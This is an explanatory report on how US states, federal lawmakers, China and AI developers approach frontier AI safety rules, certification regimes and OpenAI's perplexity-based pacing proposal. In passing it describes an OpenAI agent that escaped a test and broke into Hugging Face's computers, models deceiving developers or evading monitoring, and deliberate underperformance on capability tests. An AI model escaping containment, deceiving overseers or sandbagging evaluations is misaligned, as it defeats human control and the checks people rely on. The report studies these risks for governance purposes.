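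Auditors under Illinois's law must have no financial interest in the developer, and their fee cannot depend on what they find. They can see unredacted documents, although the developer may require them to read these on its premises without taking notes. They report on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and on how well its internal controls work. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Such an audit could reveal that a developer had skipped a test it promised to run, but the auditor does not have to decide whether the developer promised enough.

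The fines are small for large developers. A $1 million fine is 0.01% of sales for a developer with $10 billion in annual sales. If skipping a test let that developer release a model early and earn an extra $10 million, honesty would be less profitable even if one violation were certain to be detected and fined. Bad publicity and lawsuits are probably stronger deterrents.

### Four developers under the state laws

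A large American laboratory such as OpenAI or Anthropic has to comply with all three laws. It has offices, customers and money within reach of American courts, so a state could collect a fine. Moving to Texas would do little to help it avoid these laws, because New York's covers models developed, deployed or operating in the state, wherever the company has its headquarters. Finding violations would be harder than collecting fines, because the laws give officials no specific right to test a model. Officials depend mainly on developers' reports, employees who come forward and, from 2028, Illinois's auditors.

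Suppose a start-up has raised $5 billion and trained a model as capable as the leaders', but sold only $100 million of services last year. It is a frontier developer but not a large one. It has to publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It doesn't need a framework, a published risk assessment or an audit. Even these duties are hard to enforce, because the fines in the table apply only to large developers. A whistleblowing employee could sue the start-up for retaliation in California, but the state could not use SB 53 to fine it for reporting an incident late.

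The revenue test counts affiliates, meaning companies under common control, so a large company cannot avoid the threshold by moving its AI work into a subsidiary. Investors who do not control the start-up don't count. The test uses the previous year's revenue, so if the start-up's sales jumped to $5 billion in 2027, it would not become a large developer until January 2028. In the law's text in AGORA, California's legislature acknowledges that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the thresholds every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

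A Chinese developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, also counts as deploying the model under these laws. Whether Moonshot has to comply depends on its computing power and revenue, which outsiders cannot easily check. Alibaba's revenue is far above $500 million, so it would qualify as a large developer if it trained a model above the computing threshold. A state attorney general could sue either company, but a company with no American assets could ignore a judgment.

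An American company that adapts a Chinese model for its own customers would probably avoid most of these duties too. The laws define a frontier developer by the computing power it has used itself, and adapting a finished model usually takes far less than training one. Such a company could compete with OpenAI even though neither it nor the Chinese developer had given any state a safety framework.

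Finally, suppose a trading firm with $2 billion in revenue trains a frontier model and uses it only internally. Training the model makes the firm a frontier developer, and having revenue above $500 million makes it a large one, even though none of that revenue comes from selling AI. Its framework must cover internal use, including the risk that the model gets around the firm's controls, and it must regularly send the states summaries of its assessments of that risk. The state laws cover internal use more clearly than the EU's AI Act, which may not cover a model still in testing. A firm that only uses another company's model has none of these duties. Enforcement would be difficult, since an official may never learn that a secret model exists.

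Another gap is that the definition of a critical safety incident covers theft of a model or loss of control over it only if someone is killed or injured. An incident like the one in which OpenAI's agent escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's computers might therefore not count. It would count if the harm amounted to a catastrophe, or if the model had deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially greater risk of one.

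### Federal attempts to override the states

President Trump's administration has tried to limit state AI laws without a new federal law. On 11 December 2025, Trump ordered the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. His order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a statement under which federal rules could override, or preempt, some state AI laws. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the FTC "does not have the authority to preempt state law".

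Legal pressure can influence a state even without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had sued over it but before any court had ruled. EPIC complained that the new version removed important testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have been the main reason for the change, because Colorado's governor had supported a federal ban on state AI laws since at least August 2025.

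Other states have continued to legislate, and the administration's position has shifted. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that IAPP's *A View From DC* interpreted as a move towards oversight of the most powerful models, at least on national security.

That same week, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models and required large developers to be audited twice a year. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

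In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. A new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so developers would no longer fully control their content (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The BillTrack50 summary describes two stronger measures. Licensed organisations would assess whether the largest developers' frameworks adequately reduce catastrophic risk, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

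The bill would also bar states from imposing new risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting duties on developers. On 19 November, Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead, which would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. Illinois could then require stricter audits than Congress did. Stricter audits would add to developers' costs, but they need not favour one large developer over another, because each state's rules apply to every large developer operating there.

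*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that no AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that this could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws. Trump would still have to sign the standard into law unless two-thirds of each chamber voted to override his veto.

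OpenAI has endorsed the states' shared approach as the basis for a national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Its support is weak evidence about its motives, since it already publishes a framework and can easily meet most of the common requirements. Its position on audits, minimum requirements and enforcement would be stronger evidence.

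### What China requires

Chinese developers also face rules at home. The main ones are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which have been in force since August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. China has also required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025.

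In practice, a company has to register a chatbot before offering it to the public in China, which is closer to premarket approval than anything in the three American state laws. But the Chinese rules mainly cover what a chatbot tells its users, including about politics, and deal much less with whether a model could escape control or help build a weapon. They also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China. A Chinese developer may therefore bear a regulatory burden without producing the evidence that California requires.

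This may change, as China's economic planning agency announced on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Such standards could cover training and internal testing as well as public services. Their effect on competition will depend on whether they are binding and which hazards they cover.

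### The argument from international rivalry

The case for light rules usually has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Safety rules slow down domestic developers.
2. Foreign rivals do not face the same rules.
3. Losing the lead to those rivals would do serious harm.
4. Domestic rules should therefore be light.

*Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) collects official statements of this kind. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that restrictions would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". The White House's AI Action Plan that July called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". In Europe, Cédric O, a former French minister and co-founder of the AI company Mistral, had likewise warned in 2023 that the cost of complying with the AI Act "could kill Mistral".

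The first premise is weak for the existing state laws. They require documents and reports, but a developer can publish these on the day it releases a model, without waiting for approval. Anthropic's voluntary delay of at least six weeks was longer than any delay these laws impose. Mistral has survived and signed the EU's full Code of Practice, although lobbying may have made the final rules lighter than those O feared. The premise would be stronger for a law that made developers wait for permission or required expensive audits of small companies.

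The second premise is partly true. Chinese developers must follow China's rules, and American and European laws can apply to them when they offer models abroad. But American and European laws are much harder to enforce against Chinese developers. Chinese rules also target different hazards, so an American developer could still spend more than a Chinese rival on preventing catastrophes.

The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the best American models by some months. A delay like Anthropic's would take up a significant part of that lead, but theft of the model could eliminate it at once. The state laws require frameworks to cover protection against theft, and that part of a framework may help a country stay ahead.

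The short gap also limits what domestic rules can achieve. If an American developer blocks a dangerous use, someone may be able to do the same thing a few months later with a downloaded Chinese model. The delay still helps, especially if defenders use it to fix vulnerable software or improve their defences against disease.

Even if all three premises were true, they would justify rules that cause little delay, and such rules can still be strong. A government could require strong evidence while letting auditors work alongside the developer during training. Rep. Jay Obernolte wants oversight "without undermining American innovation" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*), and he still proposes independent audits for the largest developers. Chinese officials can also make the same argument, citing weak American rules as a reason to keep their own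 light, much as one country's delay in adopting a banking standard gives others a reason to wait.

The United States could use access to its large market to bind some foreign developers, by requiring any company that sells AI services there to meet the same safety standard and blocking those that refuse. This would work best for models that run on the developer's own computers. For a downloadable model, the government could apply the standard to American cloud companies that offer it and businesses that build products with it, but it could not control every private copy. A Chinese developer could also do without American customers if it had enough customers at home, as COMAC has with the C919.

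American officials have objected to foreign technology rules that single out American companies. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told Congress that "in no case can we allow discrimination to undermine our competitive advantage". A condition that applied equally to American and Chinese sellers would not discriminate in that sense. It would also remove much of the reason for light domestic rules, at least for developers that need American customers.

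## What would a common certification regime for frontier AI require?

A common regime for frontier AI would need a shared standard, inspectors with access to unreleased models, and a way to exclude developers that don't meet it. A national regulator could approve each model, an international body could certify each country's rules, or developers could agree on limits among themselves. Approval by a regulator would do the most to remove the competitive advantage of cutting safety assurance. All three options leave open how much risk is acceptable and how to check a rival state's secret work.

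### Permission to train and permission to release

*Certified Safe*, the August 2024 proposal modelled on American type certification, would apply to any model whose planned training compute exceeds a high threshold. The process has four main steps.

1. Training authorisation. The developer describes the model, gives a timetable and estimates how its capabilities will grow. The regulator verifies that the agreed safety and security measures are in place before training starts.
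2. Certification basis. While the developer trains the model under monitoring, the regulator specifies the requirements for legal release, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
3. Compliance. After training, the developer performs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. Deployment card. If the model passes, the regulator issues a card that sets the conditions for its release, with instructions for keeping it safe afterwards.

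Suppose a developer is training a model that may be good at breaking into computers. One requirement might be that ordinary users cannot get it to attack a hospital's network. The developer would hire skilled attackers to try, and if a few succeeded, the card might restrict the model to customers whose identity the developer has checked. The regulator could also test partly trained versions. If the model were far more capable halfway through training than the developer had forecast, that would be a reason to stop and add protections.

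Unlike the EU's Code of Practice, this is a market gate, so a developer that skimped on its tests might earn nothing.

*Certified Safe* identifies five obstacles to such a regime. Developers may use a model without permission, for instance internally. The regulator needs a complete and specific list of requirements, and developers need experiments that reliably test each one. A computing threshold may fail to filter out safe models, and the process could slow American innovation. An AI regulator would also lack the detailed rulebook and decades of accident investigations that an aviation authority starts with, so the paper recommends that governments and researchers improve tests and define readiness for release well before any approval law takes effect.

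American drug regulation suggests how long the delay could be. A 1938 law gave the Food and Drug Administration 60 days to reject a new drug, and Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962. A 180-day review would last about twice as long as a three-month lead over a rival. The leader would stay ahead if every rival waited equally long, but a backlog could make the waits unequal. Suppose two developers apply in the same week and the regulator has only one team that can test whether a model helps users make biological weapons. The second applicant might wait months longer for a reason unrelated to its model's safety.

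A high training-compute threshold would spare most newcomers the cost of applying, but it could also exempt the leading developers. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year were each trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A threshold of 10^26, the figure in the American state laws, would have missed these models, including some that advanced the frontier. A much lower threshold would cover them, but also many harmless models from small companies.

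Testing capabilities directly would sort models better, but the tests can't be run until a model exists. A regulator that wants to act before training must therefore use a rougher measure. It could require any developer whose last model came close to the frontier to apply for permission to train the next one, even if it planned to use little computing power.

### Certifying countries instead of models

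In 2023 Robert Trager and several co-authors proposed jurisdictional certification, in which an international body would certify states' regulation of AI and its members would restrict trade with uncertified states.

ICAO's audits of states' aviation oversight are similar, but the trade restrictions would add a penalty. Suppose a country lets its developers release models without testing whether they could help someone make a biological weapon. The body would refuse to certify the country, and members would stop their companies from buying its AI services. Every developer in the country would lose those customers, including the careful ones. This would be unfair to the careful developers, but it would give them a strong reason to demand better regulation at home.

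The scheme would partly answer the complaint that strict rules only handicap a country's own developers, because rivals in an uncertified country would lose access to members' markets. It would do less to prevent careless enforcement, which an international body might miss if it reviewed only laws and procedures.

The penalty would also be hard to use because most leading developers are American or Chinese. The body's most important decisions would therefore concern two powerful states. If it refused to certify the United States, the other members would have to give up many of the best models or back down.

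Mutual recognition would be a more modest start. The EU's AI Office could accept tests that an American auditor had already checked, much as EASA accepts many of the FAA's findings, and the developer would pay for that evidence only once. But a foreign finding is useful only if it is relevant to what the authority has to decide. Illinois's auditors, for example, will not have to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, so the AI Office could use their work as evidence but could not treat it as a finding that the model is safe enough.

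### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

Developers have also proposed holding themselves back. The idea is not entirely new, since Anderljung and colleagues suggested in 2023 that safety standards might include avoiding large jumps in capability between generations of models. In September 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued for slowing the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk both responded favourably, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

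OpenAI then proposed a way to measure the slowdown. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures for the company's models since GPT-3.5 and suggested common limits. On 30 November Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, set out a broader proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

The proposed measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as writing code and receives rewards for good results. Perplexity measures only what the model has learned in pretraining. If the model gives the N tokens of a test text probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

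exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If it raises each probability to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5. The pretraining loss that OpenAI published is the logarithm of perplexity, so the two measures rank models in the same order.

Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they had shown that their safeguards were good enough for the next step. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. It argues that cautious developers fall behind without shared rules, and says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on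 how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. In the two-firm example, that leaves the chance of detection and the penalty undefined.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's loss figures, but gave three reasons for not basing a limit on loss alone.

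Loss does not capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports comparisons that Kaplan made using Anthropic's internal capability score. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149. A limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

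A developer could also make its loss look worse without weakening the model, and Kaplan thinks this would cost almost nothing. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It would give some correct tokens a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would easily spot that trick, but subtler ones are likely. To catch those, the auditor would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. Some cases would still be unclear, because a developer may have honest reasons to change how it splits text into tokens.

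Kaplan's third concern is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build better models despite the limit.

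A limit on perplexity would also favor some companies over others. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models, but one relies mainly on better pretraining and the other on better reinforcement learning. The limit would stop only the first. Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. More measures would make it harder for developers to escape the limit by changing methods, but developers would have more to negotiate and auditors would have more to check.

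Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, because even an imperfect limit would provide more time and developers could improve it later. They would much prefer one that also restricted the build-up of unused progress. Researchers would keep finding better training methods while the limit held, and a company that broke the agreement after a year could use all of them at once. It would gain more by cheating then than in the first month, so a penalty that was large enough at the start might no longer deter it.

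### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

Agreements between rivals are suspect under competition law because they can hurt customers. Suppose two AI companies agree to delay their next models for six months. They might use the time to make the models safer, but they would also save money on computing while subscribers kept paying for the old models. A court could not tell from the agreement alone which benefit motivated the companies.

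In September 2026, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, potentially harming paid subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The suit shows that even a sincere effort to slow development could face legal risk, although public support for a slowdown is not in itself an agreement.

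AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. The Trump administration dismissed the request as an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the companies' sincerity in asking for safety regulation and an exemption at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Karpf objects that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. A freeze would tend to preserve the leader's position, although a leader that sincerely feared a disaster would also ask for one.

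In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reports that most of the competition-law experts it consulted opposed a formal antitrust exemption but thought guidance from the authorities could help. Companies could describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would object. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* also argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. An agreement to share test methods should be easier to defend than one to delay products.

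One panel member doubted that courts may weigh safety against lost competition at all, citing the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers*. The society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe work. The court rejected this defence, which is much the same as the erosion argument.

Kaplan describes Pachocki as suggesting that each developer instead adopt the same limit on its own. That would reduce the legal risk, but a company could abandon its limit whenever it liked. A law imposing the limit would be safer for the companies, because obeying a government's rule does not require an agreement with a rival. Another member of the Chamber's panel preferred regulation because the major developers had shown that they lacked the incentives to protect the public by themselves.

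### Acceptable risk and tests that age

A common regime needs a standard for when a model is safe enough. Aviation has a numerical target for catastrophic failures, and engineers can estimate the failure rates of many parts from long records. Nobody has a comparable record of AI systems escaping human control or helping terrorists.

The best approach is to start with specific requirements instead of a total probability of catastrophe. Governments that disagree about the acceptable probability might still agree that a model must not give a beginner working instructions for a biological weapon. Under *Certified Safe*, this could become a requirement with its own tests, and an international body could demand that every certified country enforce it. Developers could also agree to stop if they could no longer monitor their models reliably.

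This would give regulators something to enforce, but they would still have to decide how many failed attacks are enough to show that a safeguard works. If one country accepted a safeguard that stopped 99% of attacks and another required 99.9%, the first would let through ten times as many attacks. A list of forbidden abilities also wouldn't cover dangers that nobody had thought of. The question of acceptable risk is therefore still largely unanswered, and OpenAI leaves society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence.

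Outdated tests are a more manageable problem. *Certified Safe* would have the regulator set the requirements while the developer was training the model, so the regulator could use recent tests each time. An international body could update its standards too, although states usually negotiate slowly. But if the tests change often, a developer that applied in March might face easier ones than a rival that applied in September. A regulator could reduce that advantage by retesting models already on the market and changing their deployment cards.

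Perplexity is less likely than an exam to become too easy, because a model can usually get a little better at predicting text. But Pachocki acknowledges that the lowest achievable perplexity is unknown, that perplexity does not correspond to particular dangers, and that comparing companies is difficult. Larsen and colleagues think an outside organisation could fairly easily solve the last problem by testing all their models on the same text.

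Any limit on capability also gives developers a reason to do worse on tests, because a lower score would let them continue training. Examiners would therefore have to look for deliberate underperformance.

### Models that never go on sale

Anthropic's figures included three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, that it had not released by early December. According to 机器之心, the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. A regime that examined models only at release would not have covered any of the three, even if the company was already using them to build their successors.

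*Certified Safe* would require permission before training, so it would cover models that a developer uses only internally. OpenAI's proposed limit would also cover them, because a developer can measure perplexity before selling a model. Jurisdictional certification would cover them only if the international standard required national laws to regulate internal use. Otherwise, the trade restrictions would apply only to products and would miss a secret model that helps with research.

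It is harder to find out whether a company is obeying. The best method so far is to place outside evaluators inside the company. According to the headings in Mowshowitz's review, the five principles that Amodei proposed for legislation in November were "Embedded Evaluators With Employee-Like Access", risk assessments, testing and auditing, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a general slowing of the frontier. An evaluator who can talk to engineers and see which models they use could notice an undeclared model. *Certified Safe* also recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers. With enough evaluators, a government could probably monitor the companies on its own territory reasonably well.

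### Copied weights and secret projects

Nobody can recall a model once it has been downloaded, so a regulator would have to judge its safety before release and assume that users will remove the safeguards. A model that is safe behind a company's filters might qualify for sale as an online service but not for release as a download. This would disadvantage developers that rely on open release, but for a reason related to safety.

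Strict security during training, which *Certified Safe* would require before work begins, would also reduce the risk of theft. None of the proposals adequately addresses dangerous weights that are already public.

An agreement between the leading American developers would be particularly vulnerable to open models from outside it. Suppose the best open-weight models are six months behind, their makers keep progressing at the same pace, and the leaders stop advancing for nine months. The open-weight models would catch up after six months and be three months ahead by the end. To prevent this, the agreement would need to include their makers or end before they caught up.

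Verification between rival states is the hardest part of any worldwide regime. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and check records of how long they ran, without seeing the model or its training data. *Certified Safe* calls for better ways to track and detect the use of computing power. Such monitoring could work well for very large projects that both sides have declared.

A limit based on computing power would work less well as training became more efficient. Suppose each chip performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Training a model with 10^26 operations in about 23 days would take 100,000 chips. A model that needed only 10^25 operations would take 10,000 chips in the same time, and a state could more easily hide those or run the training among ordinary work. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a METR employee argues that perplexity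 is a better basis for limits than computing power because efficiency gains seem to be a large part of the recent acceleration.

But perplexity is harder to verify abroad. Inspectors from a rival state would need to run the model on a test text, or watch someone else do it, and be sure that it was the host country's best model and that nobody had disguised its abilities. Pachocki accepts that even publishing the figure gives competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's progress. Governments would be at least as reluctant as companies to reveal their military projects.

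Inspectors could confirm that a declared model met the standard, but they could not rule out that a state had undeclared models. Trade restrictions would give a state a reason to declare models it wanted to sell abroad, but little reason to declare those it used only for its own research or defence.
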